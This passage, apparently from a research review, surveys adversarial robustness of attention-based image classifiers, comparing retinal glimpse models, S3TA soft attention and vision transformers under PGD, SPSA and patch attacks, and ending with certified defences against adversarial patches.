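where $p_t$ is the prediction after the look. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.8 per look, so a given drop in the loss is worth about half as much at the fourth look as at the first. The saliency map itself depends only on the image. If the recognition stream is undecided between two breeds of dog, that has no influence on where the model looks next.

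At each look, the recognition stream receives a sample of 64 × 64 pixels, extracts features with its own convolutional layers, merges them into a recurrent state and makes a new prediction. The single-crop sampler takes one patch around the fixation point. The double-crop sampler adds a wider patch at lower resolution. The retinal sampler blurs the image more strongly with distance from the fixation point and then resamples it unevenly. A point at distance $\rho$ from the centre of the sample takes its value from distance

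$$e=\frac{N\sinh(2b\rho/N)}{2\sinh(bn/N)}$$

in the image, where $N$ and $n$ are the widths of the image and the sample and $b$ sets the unevenness. With $N=224$, $n=64$ and the paper's setting of $b=12$, neighbouring sampling points lie about 0.8 pixels apart at the fixation point and about 12 pixels apart at the edge.

### Attack success with each sampler

Choi and colleagues trained the models on ImageNet100, here 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with four looks per image and no adversarial training. They then attacked 1,000 images with L∞ PGD, using 100 steps of $\varepsilon/20$, while the models took 12 looks at each image. The attack's loss included the predictions after all 12 looks. Because they added Gaussian noise to the fixation points, they used EOT, averaging the gradient over 40 runs at every step. The baselines were a feedforward convolutional network and the soft-attention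 model of Zoran and colleagues, also without adversarial training.

The table gives clean accuracy and the success rate of the untargeted attack, where lower is more robust:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal sampler | 75.56% | 28.7% | 43.1% | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| Double crop | 81.21% | 51.0% | 71.5% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| Single crop | 75.14% | 64.4% | 82.1% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
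| Soft attention | 83.12% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Feedforward network | 81.75% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

These rates seem to count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, because a single-step attack on the retinal sampler at $\varepsilon=0.002$ succeeded on 21.99% of images, less than the 24% that this model gets wrong without any attack. If so, robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. At $\varepsilon=0.002$, it is roughly 54% for the retinal sampler, 40% for the double crop, 27% for the single crop and 8% for the feedforward network. At $\varepsilon=0.007$, it is about 16% for the retinal sampler and less than 3% for every other model.

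Even the largest of these budgets is less than two levels out of 255. On a smaller sample of 100 images, PGD succeeded against the retinal sampler in 90.7% of cases at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and in all of them at $\varepsilon=0.02$. Retinal warping also failed at $\varepsilon=0.02$. Choi and colleagues found that a feedforward network with adversarial training was more robust to a targeted attack than all the models in the table.

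*Human Eyes–Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks Are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, added a training stage on photographs with several objects, but the results hardly changed. At $\varepsilon=0.002$, the attack succeeded in 28.2% of cases against the retinal sampler, 49.2% against the double crop, 65.1% against the single crop and 91.5% against the feedforward network.

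### Whether the gradient reached the gaze

Neither version states whether the attack's gradient reached the choice of fixation point. Both describe the samplers as fully differentiable, so the gradient can pass from a glimpse back to the pixels. But backpropagation can't pass through the random draw of a fixation point, and neither version mentions a differentiable substitute for the draw or the extra REINFORCE term. The attack therefore probably treated the fixation points as fixed apart from the noise.

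In a convergence test in the appendix of the 2022 preprint, the success rate hardly changed after 100 steps. An attack with a frozen gaze can pass such a test, as it did on the two-patch model.

SPSA was too weak against the retinal sampler to fill this gap. On the sample of 100 images, it succeeded in 5.4% of cases at $\varepsilon=0.007$ and 27.0% at $\varepsilon=0.03$, compared with 78.3% and 100% for PGD. Random fixation points make the loss noisy, and the noise is probably worst for the retinal sampler because a small shift of the fixation point rearranges its whole sample of the image.

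The SPSA results in the journal version make the retinal sampler look much more robust than it is. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, SPSA attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time against the retinal sampler and 100% of the time against the feedforward network, but the preprint's PGD result shows that the retinal sampler had no robustness left at the same budget.

### The sampler, the gaze policy and the number of looks

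Most of the gain comes from the sampler. The three active models share the same gaze-stream design and take the same number of looks, but at $\varepsilon=0.002$ the attack success rate is 36 percentage points lower with the retinal sampler than with the single crop. The retinal sampler combines blur, uneven spacing and shrinking, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Shrinking alone accounted for most of GFNet's gain in the transfer tests. A feedforward network given the whole image at 64 × 64 pixels would be the natural control for shrinking here. The paper's feedforward baseline receives the whole image, but the paper doesn't give the input size.

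Learning where to look doesn't seem to improve robustness. In the discussion of the journal version, Choi and colleagues report no significant difference between learned fixation points and random or preset ones, though they don't show the data. They suggest that objects in ImageNet are so large that random points usually land on them too, and that a difference might appear with smaller objects. This is plausible but hasn't been tested.

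This comparison also tests whether the missing gradient explains the retinal sampler's advantage. A perturbation cannot move random or preset fixation points, so EOT gives the attacker the complete gradient for those models. If they are about as robust as the model with the learned gaze, the advantage can't come mainly from freezing the gaze during the attack. The learned-gaze model could still be less robust than measured, because it is the only one whose gaze an attacker can steer.

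Moving the gaze matters for robustness, even if learning where to move it does not. Without inhibition of return, the model kept looking at nearly the same place and its robustness dropped noticeably. Choi and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with an experiment on individual glimpses. They computed a targeted perturbation for one fixation point, then another for that point plus a second one in the lower left corner. They then tested each perturbed image from 32 × 32 fixation points, resetting the recurrent state each time, and recorded how strongly the model favoured the target class.

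All the models were most vulnerable near the attacked fixation point, but the vulnerable area was smallest with the retinal sampler. Adding the second fixation point to the attack shrank this area further for the retinal sampler and left it about the same for the crops. Moving a crop by a few pixels only shifts its content, and a convolutional network's features shift with it, so the perturbation keeps working. With the retinal sampler, the same move changes the scale and sharpness of everything in the sample. A perturbation therefore has to work on many different versions of the object at once, with the same small perturbation budget split among them.

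The number of looks has a similar effect, though Choi and colleagues plot it without giving numbers. The targeted attack covered 12 looks. Its success rate against the retinal sampler fell over those looks and kept falling when the model took 12 more. Against the crops and the soft-attention model, the success rate stayed level or rose.

The plot doesn't fully support their conclusion that the model can correct its mistakes by looking longer. When a targeted attack fails, the model has avoided the target class, but its answer may still be wrong. The attack also ignored looks 13 to 24, so the continued fall may have occurred only because the attacker did not know how long the model would look. Attacking all 24 looks and measuring accuracy on the correct class would resolve both problems.

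### Log-polar glimpses

Kiritani and Ono had combined a learned gaze with a retina-like sampler two years earlier. Their sensor samples the image on rings around the fixation point. The sampling points are evenly spaced in angle $\theta$ and in log-distance $\rho=\ln d$, where $d$ is the distance from the fixation point, so each ring is larger than the one inside it by a constant factor. Turning an object around the fixation point shifts the sample along $\theta$, and enlarging it shifts the sample along $\rho$, so a convolutional network can recognise it in many sizes and orientations.

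The first fixation point is random, within the central quarter of the image's longer side in each direction, and the model draws every later one from a Gaussian around the output of its "where" pathway. With ten glimpses and an average over 20 runs, its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 64.8%. Kiritani and Ono ran the attacks on a single run of ten glimpses, with $\varepsilon=2/255$ (about 0.008) under L∞:

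| Attack and image size | Images tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 49.8% | 6.2% | 88% |
| PGD, original size | 1,000 | 55.9% | 29.0% | 48% |
| SPSA, 224 × 224 | 300 | 52.0% | 33.7% | 35% |
| SPSA, original size | 300 | 58.7% | 53.0% | 10% |

The 29.0% at original size would be remarkable for a model without adversarial training, but the attack may have been too weak. Its gradient came only from the "what" pathway, and Kiritani and Ono don't mention averaging it over several runs, although the fixation points are random. Each run reads a different subset of pixels and gives no gradient for the rest. Because the number of sampling points is fixed, the sensor skips more pixels on a larger image, so an attack based on single runs gets weaker as the image grows, whether or not adversarial examples become rarer. Reducing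 PGD's step size from 0.5/255 to 0.2/255 raised its success rate, which also suggests that the attack depended on its settings.

Elsayed and colleagues provide a comparison with ordinary crops, using the same budget and nearly the same PGD attack on ImageNet. Besides Saccader, they tested DRAM, a successor of the recurrent attention model with a strong convolutional network and a gaze policy trained by REINFORCE. Its classifier received only crops of 77 × 77 pixels. Although PGD's gradient again bypassed the gaze policy, the attack reduced DRAM's accuracy from 66.6% to 0.9%. SPSA reduced it to 5.2%. A learned sequence of crops therefore gave almost no protection at two levels, consistent with the single-crop results of Choi and colleagues.

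Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether random fixation points would help. They also point out that a non-differentiable gaze may hinder adversarial training, because the training itself requires strong attacks.

### A gaze with a gradient

*Multi-Glimpse Network* (Tan, Dong and Ma, 2021) avoids the non-differentiable choice. Its model starts with the whole image shrunk from 224 to 96 pixels. A localisation network then outputs the size of the next region and its horizontal and vertical position, and the model resamples that region to 96 × 96 pixels by interpolation. Small changes in these values change the glimpse smoothly, so the entire model can learn by backpropagation. After four glimpses, the model combines their features using an attention layer and classifies the image.

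Four steps of PGD, with $\varepsilon=4/255$ under L∞, reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 7.6% accuracy and the Multi-Glimpse Network with the same backbone to 44.2%, according to the paper's abstract. Both models were tested on a custom selection of 100 ImageNet classes, without adversarial training. With more steps, the Multi-Glimpse Network's accuracy fell to 10.86% after 300, and the ResNet-50's fell to 0.96% after only 20. Most of the Multi-Glimpse Network's apparent robustness at four steps therefore came from the attack's slow progress. Each step was 1/255, so a pixel could change by the full 4/255 only if all four steps moved it in the same direction.

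The gaze route raises a further problem, even though it has a gradient. Tan and colleagues found that gradients through the localisation network exploded in training. They therefore inserted an operation that leaves the forward pass unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a factor $s$ of 0.01 or 0.02 on the way back. In the notation of the section on gradients, an attacker who backpropagates through the model as it stands gets

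$$\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial x}+s\,\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial l_t}\,\frac{dl_t}{dx}$$

in place of the correct sum, and a route that passes through several gaze decisions shrinks by $s$ each time.

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so this operation doesn't weaken the attack where the content route and the gaze route agree in sign. Where they disagree, the content route now determines the sign unless the gaze route's gradient was 50 to 100 times larger. Practically every pixel has a content route, because the first glimpse covers the whole image. An attacker can remove the operation from a copy of the model without changing its predictions, although the exploding gradients then return and may need clipping. Tan and colleagues don't say whether they removed it for the attack.

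They suspect that the remaining advantage comes from ensembling, since the model combines the features of four glimpses. Shrinking the glimpses is another possible explanation, as in GFNet. On images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 53.24% accuracy, compared with 55.03% for one shrunken glimpse and 57.36% for two. Measuring accuracy under PGD after each glimpse would show how much the later glimpses help against an attacker.

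### Steering the gaze and adding looks

An attacker can steer the gaze by attacking the gaze policy directly. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the random draw has no derivative, but the probability of each location does, because the saliency map, the mask and the softmax are all differentiable. The attacker can therefore pick an uninformative location $l^*$ and use PGD to increase the log-probability of looking there, $\log\pi(l^*\mid x)$. Distorting the saliency map affects all 12 looks, because the same map guides each of them.

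Inhibition of return makes it harder to misdirect the model's gaze, because once the model has looked at a decoy, the mask sets the score there to zero and the attacker needs another decoy for the next look. The retinal sampler should also limit the damage, since each sample still contains the rest of the scene in coarse form, whereas a single crop can miss the object entirely. Random fixation points did little harm on ImageNet, so an attacker may gain little by sending the gaze to an arbitrary place, but the worst fixation point could do much more harm than a random one.

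Some models use the classifier itself to choose where to look. Akkaya and colleagues describe FoveaTer, a foveated vision transformer from 2021 that chooses each fixation point from the attention weights of its final layer. Its fixation points and its classification therefore depend on the same features, so one perturbation could disrupt both.

The gated transformer of Akkaya and colleagues was more accurate under attack when it processed fewer tokens. On naturally corrupted images, however, its accuracy fell from 62.9% with all tokens to 48.2% with a target of a fifth of them. If the gate removed misleading information in general, it would probably help somewhat on corrupted images too. The opposite trends are another reason to suspect that the gate masks gradients.

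If a model adjusts how much it processes for each image, an attacker can also target the amount of computation. The attacker can try to keep the model's confidence below the stopping threshold, so that it takes every available look even if its final answer is correct. The added computation can't exceed that of a full run. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the Multi-Glimpse Network needs 0.77 billion operations for one glimpse and 3.17 billion for four, so an attack could roughly quadruple the computation for an image that needs only one glimpse. For the gated transformer with a target of half the tokens, forcing every token through the gate would take about 54% more computation than the average. In a system with a fixed time limit, such as a camera on a vehicle, this delay could matter as much as a wrong label.

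### Comparison with human viewers

Several of these papers argue from human vision. Their main evidence is *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans* (2018), an experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues. As Kiritani and Ono summarise it, small perturbations could mislead people who saw an image for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, but not people who could look for long enough. Choi and colleagues add that such a short display leaves no time for a second glance, and infer that eye movements contribute to human robustness.

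But the experiment doesn't isolate eye movements, because a longer display also gives the brain time for feedback and recurrent processing, which can happen while the eyes stay still. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* cites the same finding in support of slower recurrent computation that involves no eye movements. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing the images for longer while viewers keep their eyes on one point. The closest equivalent test in the models removed inhibition of return, and robustness dropped although recurrent processing continued.

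Longer viewing may not remove the effect entirely either. Veerabadran and others reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that perturbations made for neural networks also bias people's choices between images when people have more time to look. This slight bias in a forced choice is a far weaker effect than a classifier's confident errors.

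People have also been tested only against transfer attacks, because nobody can compute gradients through a human visual system. It is unknown how well human vision would withstand a perturbation optimised for its own eye movements.

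## Soft attention over the whole image

The crops and retinal samples in the previous section discard pixels before the classifier receives them. A soft-attention model instead processes the whole image with a convolutional network, then weights the resulting features. Zoran and colleagues ran the most detailed robustness tests of such a model, using their own S3TA (soft, sequential, spatial, top-down attention).

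### How S3TA works

S3TA classifies a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels as follows:

1. A modified ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, processes the photograph once. Its output is a map of 28 × 28 locations with 2,048 numbers each. At location $i$, the first 32 numbers form a key $k_i$ and the other 2,016 form a value $v_i$.
2. The model appends a fixed vector $s_i$ of 64 numbers to each key and each value. These vectors, called the spatial basis, encode the position of each location with sine and cosine waves.
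3. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a state of 1,024 numbers, controls the looks. At step $t$, a small network turns the LSTM's state and its latest class scores into a query $q_t$. The inner product of the query with the key and the spatial basis gives each location a score, and a softmax turns the scores into an attention map.
4. The model multiplies the values by the attention map and sums them over all 784 locations. The result is an answer vector $a_t$.
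5. The LSTM uses the answer to update its state, and the model returns to step 3. After 2, 4, 8 or 16 rounds, another small network converts the state into scores for the 1,000 classes.

Written out, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp\big(q_t\cdot[k_i,s_i]\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(q_t\cdot[k_j,s_j]\big)},\qquad a_t=\sum_{i=1}^{784}\alpha_{t,i}\,[v_i,s_i].$$

The sum discards the layout of the image, so the spatial basis is the only explicit record of where a feature came from. The model has four attention heads, so at every step it produces four queries, four attention maps and four answers.

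"Top-down" means that the queries come from the LSTM's state. If two classes remain plausible, the model can query for a feature that separates them, which the gaze policy of Choi and colleagues could not do. The first query is the same for every image because the LSTM hasn't received any image input yet, so the two-step version makes only one query that depends on the image.

S3TA uses soft attention, so it has access to the whole image. Zoran and colleagues expected it to be robust partly because a single attention map weights all the value channels together. An ordinary ResNet averages each channel separately over the image, which can discard information about whether two features occurred in the same place.

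S3TA has one advantage for an evaluator. Every operation in it is differentiable, so PGD's gradient includes the perturbation's effect on the attention maps.

### Results with adversarial training

Zoran and colleagues trained all their models only on adversarial examples, which they generated using targeted PGD with a random target class, either 10 or 30 steps, and an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon=16/255$. They compared S3TA with a ResNet-152 trained the same way and with DENOISE, an adversarially trained network with layers that filter noise out of its features. DENOISE was the most robust published model on ImageNet at the time. The table gives accuracy under targeted PGD at the same budget, and the last column gives the share of images the model assigned to the attacker's target class.

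| Model | Training attack | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Attack success, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 steps | 70.7% | 36.9% | 29.5% | 55.8% |
| S3TA, 2 looks | 10 steps | 72.3% | 40.1% | 34.0% | 50.4% |
| S3TA, 4 looks | 10 steps | 72.5% | 42.5% | 38.0% | 47.5% |
| S3TA, 8 looks | 10 steps | 72.1% | 42.6% | 38.5% | 47.1% |
| S3TA, 16 looks | 10 steps | 72.5% | 44.2% | 38.7% | 48.2% |
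| ResNet-152 | 30 steps | 63.6% | 39.6% | 36.2% | 41.4% |
| DENOISE | 30 steps | 66.0% | 45.8% | 43.4% | 32.5% |
| S3TA, 16 looks | 30 steps | 64.6% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 24.9% |

With either kind of training, 16-look S3TA was 9 to 10 points more accurate under attack than ResNet-152. It beat DENOISE by 2.7 points, although its clean accuracy was slightly lower.

These accuracies depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Under an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, the strongest S3TA model had 9.8% accuracy with 200 PGD steps and the same budget of 16/255, compared with 46.1% under the targeted attack. It still did better than DENOISE (7.5%), ResNet-152 (6.3%) and LLR (6.1%), a rival method that trains a network to have a nearly linear loss around each image. At a budget of 4/255, S3TA (46.75%) and LLR (47.0%) were well ahead of ResNet-152 (39.7%) and DENOISE (38.9%).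 S3TA was therefore competitive with the best defences of its time.

### More looks and a larger feature map

Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which a model can withstand stronger attacks by taking more attention steps. Most of the benefit comes from the first few attention steps. Going from two to four raised accuracy under 1,000-step PGD by 4 points, but going from four to 16 added only 0.7, and the attack success rate was slightly higher with 16 than with four. With 10,000 PGD steps on a sample of 2,200 images, the model was 1.5 points more accurate with 16 attention steps than with four.

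Each row of the table is a separate network, trained from the start for its own number of looks, except that the 16-look network began with fewer. The experiment therefore compares architectures with different amounts of computation, rather than testing one model that looks longer when an attack is strong.

Under 1,000-step PGD, 16-look S3TA trained with 10-step attacks was more accurate than ResNet-152 trained with 30-step attacks (38.7% against 36.2%), and Zoran and colleagues describe it as more robust. With 10,000 steps, its lead shrank to 0.2 points, or about four of the 2,200 images. By attack success rate, however, the ResNet was more robust (41.4% against 48.2% for S3TA). Much of S3TA's advantage in accuracy under attack came from its clean accuracy, which was 9 points higher.

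The comparison also lacks a control for the size of the feature map. An ordinary ResNet-152 ends with a map of 7 × 7 locations. Zoran and colleagues removed most of the downsampling to give the attention mechanism more locations to choose from, so S3TA's map is 28 × 28. The last stage of the network therefore works on 16 times as many locations, which takes much more computation and preserves finer spatial detail. Zoran and colleagues report no results for a ResNet-152 with the larger map and ordinary average pooling, so the larger map could explain part of the gain.

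Comparisons between S3TA models with different numbers of looks don't have this problem, because the models all use the same type of vision network. Under 10-step training, ResNet-152 and 16-look S3TA are 9.2 points apart. Going from two looks to 16 accounts for 4.7 of those points. The other 4.5 are the gap between ResNet-152 and two-look S3TA, which differ in the map, the attention and the LSTM all at once.

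### How much the masking checks could detect

The SPSA test could hardly have detected gradient masking. SPSA made the models output the target class on only about 2% of 1,000 images, while 250-step PGD did so on 24% to 39% of the test set for the three models with 30-step training. An attack this weak would also miss most adversarial examples that PGD missed because of masked gradients. S3TA had the lowest accuracy of the three models under SPSA (59.6%, compared with 61.9% for ResNet-152 and 63.7% for DENOISE), but Zoran and colleagues rightly consider these differences uninformative.

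The smooth loss plots have a different limitation. Each plot varies the image along two directions: the worst perturbation PGD found and a random one. If PGD missed a more harmful direction, the plot would almost certainly not show it.

The attack with the Adam optimiser is the most useful check, because it found errors that PGD had missed. It raised the success rate only from 23.5% to 27.0%, so most of the additional errors were predictions of classes other than the target. But changing the optimiser doesn't change the loss, and Zoran and colleagues report no attack with a loss applied at every look or to the attention maps.

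### Perturbations that redirect attention

Some of the successful perturbations worked by moving S3TA's attention. In one example, the attacker altered a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, to make the model classify it as a bloodhound. Zoran and colleagues plotted the attention maps of all four heads over 16 looks. Some heads stayed on the bird, while others moved to a group of branches in the background. Up close, the perturbed branches look a little like a bloodhound, and this resemblance was enough to change the model's answer, though a person would hardly notice it.

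Other perturbations contained larger structures from the target class, such as a camel's head on the bark of a tree, a snake on the ground or a locomotive. These usually developed from something already in the photograph. In the examples shown, perturbations against the adversarially trained ResNet-152 contained only small, disconnected features of the target class. Zoran and colleagues suggest that the structures are larger with attention because it pools features from large parts of the image, so the gradient reaches distant pixels directly. They also suggest that the repeated looks may attend to more places, which gives the attacker more places to change.

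Many successful perturbations had no visible structure, and structured ones were much more common halfway through training than at the end. Perturbations of 16 levels out of 255 can be plainly visible. Zoran and colleagues ask whether a perturbation still counts as adversarial if the image actually looks like the target class.

The examples show that attention can move under attack, but not how many errors this causes. The paper doesn't test this, though an evaluator could do so by giving the model the attacked image's features with the clean image's attention maps. If most answers became correct again, the redirected attention would be the main cause of the errors. If few did, the attack would work mainly by changing the features.

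### The same mechanism without adversarial training

Choi and colleagues trained S3TA without adversarial examples, as a baseline for their retinal model, and it had almost no robustness. At $\varepsilon=0.002$, untargeted PGD succeeded in 94.4% of cases against S3TA and 90.1% against a feedforward network. But at $\varepsilon=0.003$, their targeted attack succeeded less often against S3TA (72.6%) than against the feedforward network (83.5%). At $\varepsilon=0.007$, it succeeded in more than 99% of cases against both.

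These results are compatible with those of Zoran and colleagues because the two experiments measure different things. Choi and colleagues measured how much robustness the attention mechanism provides by itself and found practically none. Zoran and colleagues measured how robust a model becomes when every training image is an adversarial example. Attention may make that training more effective without providing any protection on its own. A network with a larger feature map and several looks has more ways to combine evidence, but ordinary training does not favor combinations that resist an attacker. Elsayed and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about hard attention.

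The attacker's goal may explain some of the remaining difference. S3TA had a small advantage over a feedforward network in Choi and colleagues' targeted attacks, and most of Zoran's evidence also comes from targeted attacks. The number of looks also differed, because Choi and colleagues attacked S3TA across three times as many looks as it was trained for. The attack success rate didn't fall with more looks, so more looks don't seem to make a trained soft-attention model safer, at least without adversarial training.

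The explanation is still based on comparing two papers that use different datasets, budgets and vision networks. Training S3TA and a ResNet with the same feature map, each with and without adversarial examples, would show how much attention adds to robustness.

### Vision transformers and matched training

Vision transformers (ViTs) are by far the most common models with soft attention. In every layer, the token for each image patch (often 16 × 16 pixels) produces a query, a key and a value, then takes an average of all the tokens' values, weighted by how well its query matches their keys. Unlike S3TA, whose queries come from a recurrent state that changes from look to look, a ViT computes the queries for all tokens at once from the image itself, so there is no sequence of looks.

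Early tests suggested that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) reported this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, for perturbations under several norms and for adaptive attacks with expectation over transformation (EOT). *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) found the same under white-box and transfer attacks. It attributed the advantage to transformers learning features that contain fewer of the high-frequency patterns that small perturbations easily disturb.

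However, the models in these comparisons also differed in size and training data. The three original ViTs that Shao and colleagues tested had 49 to 304 million parameters and were trained on 14 million images, while most of the convolutional networks were smaller and were trained only on ImageNet. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) therefore compared two models of similar size, DeiT-S and ResNet-50. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, and the models reached almost the same clean accuracy (76.8% and 76.9%).

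Without adversarial training, DeiT-S had a small lead under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=0.001$, a quarter of a level, with 22.1% accuracy against 17.8%. At 4/255, both models had 0%. After adversarial training at 4/255, DeiT-S seemed clearly better, with 35.50% against 26.41% for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues then changed one component of ResNet-50. They replaced its activation function, ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use. Its accuracy rose to 35.51%, so the attention mechanism was not needed to explain the gap. (S3TA uses ReLU throughout, so a smoother activation function can't explain its gain.)

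The training recipes still differed. The usual data augmentation for transformers, which distorts and mixes training images, made adversarial training of DeiT-S collapse until Bai and colleagues introduced it gradually over the first ten epochs. ResNet-50 became unstable with the same augmentation and collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, so each model kept its own recipe. In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues object that a common recipe may suit one architecture better than another, and they prefer to compare models as their designers tuned them. This is reasonable for choosing between finished models, but it can't isolate the effect of attention. Their results also point to other causes, since convolutional networks come closer to transformers in robustness when they use the transformers' activation function, larger filters and other features.

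The results of other early comparisons depended on the attack. According to a summary in *MIMIR* (2023), Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ResNets were more robust than transformers of the same size under the single-step FGSM attack but less robust under PGD.

### Patches that capture the attention

Adversarial patches exploit dot-product attention more directly. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain why standard attacks tend to neglect the attention weights. An attention head computes $A(X)\,XW_V$, where $X$ contains the tokens, $W_V$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $A(X)$ contains the attention weights, which depend on $X$. By the product rule, the gradient has one part that runs through the tokens' content and another through the attention weights. In the trained transformers they examined, the second part was typically about 20 times smaller.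 PGD therefore treats the attention weights almost as constants, much as it treats the fixation points when a model's gaze is frozen.

Because of the softmax, the gradient can be small even when a large change to a token's score would have a large effect. Suppose that a token has an attention weight of 0.001. The gradient at that point is small, and raising the score by 1 lifts the weight only to 0.0027. Raising the score by 7, however, lifts the weight to 0.52, and the token then dominates the sum.

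Lovisotto and colleagues solve this by attacking the scores before the softmax. If $B_{ji}$ is the score that query $j$ gives to key $i$, and $i^*$ is the token under the patch, the attacker maximises

$$L_{kq}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}B_{ji^*},$$

the average score that all $n$ queries give to the patch. The attack combines this loss over all heads and layers and adds it to the usual classification loss. A variant counts only the query of the class token, the token from which the model reads its answer.

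The attack placed a 16 × 16-pixel patch in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The patch covers 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image and exactly one token. The table gives accuracy after 250 steps of untargeted PGD, and its last column shows results for the class-token variant.

| Model | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
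| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |

Even without the attention loss, the transformers were much weaker than ResNet-50 under PGD with momentum. Adding the loss made the largest difference for ViT-B with 384-pixel images, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the area. For DeiT-B it lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so attention is harder to capture in some transformers than in others. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's position may favour ResNet-50, because a patch in the centre could harm a convolutional network more.

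A gradient-free attack would not have exposed the weakness. Random search left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, compared with 13.5% under plain PGD. The loss from *Patch-Fool* (2022), which maximises the attention weights after the softmax, left 17.5%, presumably because the same small gradients limit it. S3TA also computes its attention maps with a softmax over inner products, so PGD may underuse its attention weights too. Attacking S3TA with a loss on its scores before the softmax would test this.

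The same attack works on DETR, an object detector that passes convolutional features through a transformer. On 100 images, a 64 × 64 patch near the corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image, reduced one version's mean average precision (a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 100) from 54.4 to 2.1. Lovisotto and colleagues ignored detections that overlapped mostly with the patch, so the patch suppressed detections of objects elsewhere in the scene. For this version, a loss on only the first transformer layer's attention scores was just as effective.

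Bai and colleagues got a seemingly contradictory result with an attack that chose its patches from a dictionary of textures and did not target attention. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Data augmentation also explained the difference, since ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with random distortions and CutMix, a method that pastes part of one training image into another. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that transformers ignore naturally corrupted patches better than ResNets do but are significantly more vulnerable to adversarial ones. Attention can give little weight to an uninformative patch, but an attacker designs the patch to attract weight.

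### The position in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly agree that attention does not make transformers inherently more robust to attack. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, concludes that many early claims of greater robustness rested on unfair comparisons, and that convolutional networks can match or beat transformers against PGD under controlled conditions. It also describes transformers as more fragile during adversarial training. *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) tested models on photographs of skin diseases. An undefended transformer had the highest accuracy on clean images but did worse under attack than two older convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. Adversarial training raised the transformer's accuracy on attacked images from 27.6% to 90.0%.

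With the right training, transformers may still be more robust than convolutional networks. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Dingeto and Kim proposed a regularisation method in 2024 that achieves this. Such a result would apply to the architecture and training together, as it does for S3TA.

The evidence that attention helps is stronger for difficult images that no attacker has altered. In the matched comparison by Bai and colleagues, DeiT-S was 9 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, and further tests showed that most of the advantage on such images came from the architecture. S3TA also outperformed ResNet-152 and DENOISE on ImageNet-A, although a ResNet that weights channels instead of locations did even better. *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis* (2023) applied S3TA's central idea to a transformer,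 feeding the transformer's output back to guide a second round of attention. This improved results on corrupted photographs and ImageNet-A by about 1% to 5%.

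## Guarantees from models that see only part of an image

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change of a stated kind can alter the output on a given image. R-Blur's certificates came from adding Gaussian noise, but a proof against adversarial patches can rely on the limited view alone, because a patch has no effect on a view that doesn't contain it.

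### Counting votes from bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, classify an image by a vote among vertical bands. Their method, derandomized smoothing, takes a band of width $s$ starting at every column, and bands that reach the right edge continue at the left. A network classifies each band separately, with all other pixels replaced by a special "no data" value. Each band casts one vote for every class whose score passes a threshold, or no vote if no score does. The method predicts the class with the most votes.

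Suppose a patch of width $m$ occupies columns $i$ to $i+m-1$. A band that starts at column $j$ covers columns $j$ to $j+s-1$, so it overlaps the patch only if

$$i-s+1\le j\le i+m-1.$$

This leaves $m+s-1$ possible starting columns. At worst, the patch removes one vote for the leading class $c$ in each of these bands and adds one for a rival $c'$. If $n_c(x)$ is the number of votes for $c$ on the clean image $x$, and $x'$ is the patched image, then

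$$n_c(x')-n_{c'}(x')\;\ge\;n_c(x)-n_{c'}(x)-2(m+s-1).$$

A patch therefore cannot overturn a lead of more than $2(m+s-1)$ votes. (A lead of exactly that size is enough if the rule for breaking ties favours $c$.)

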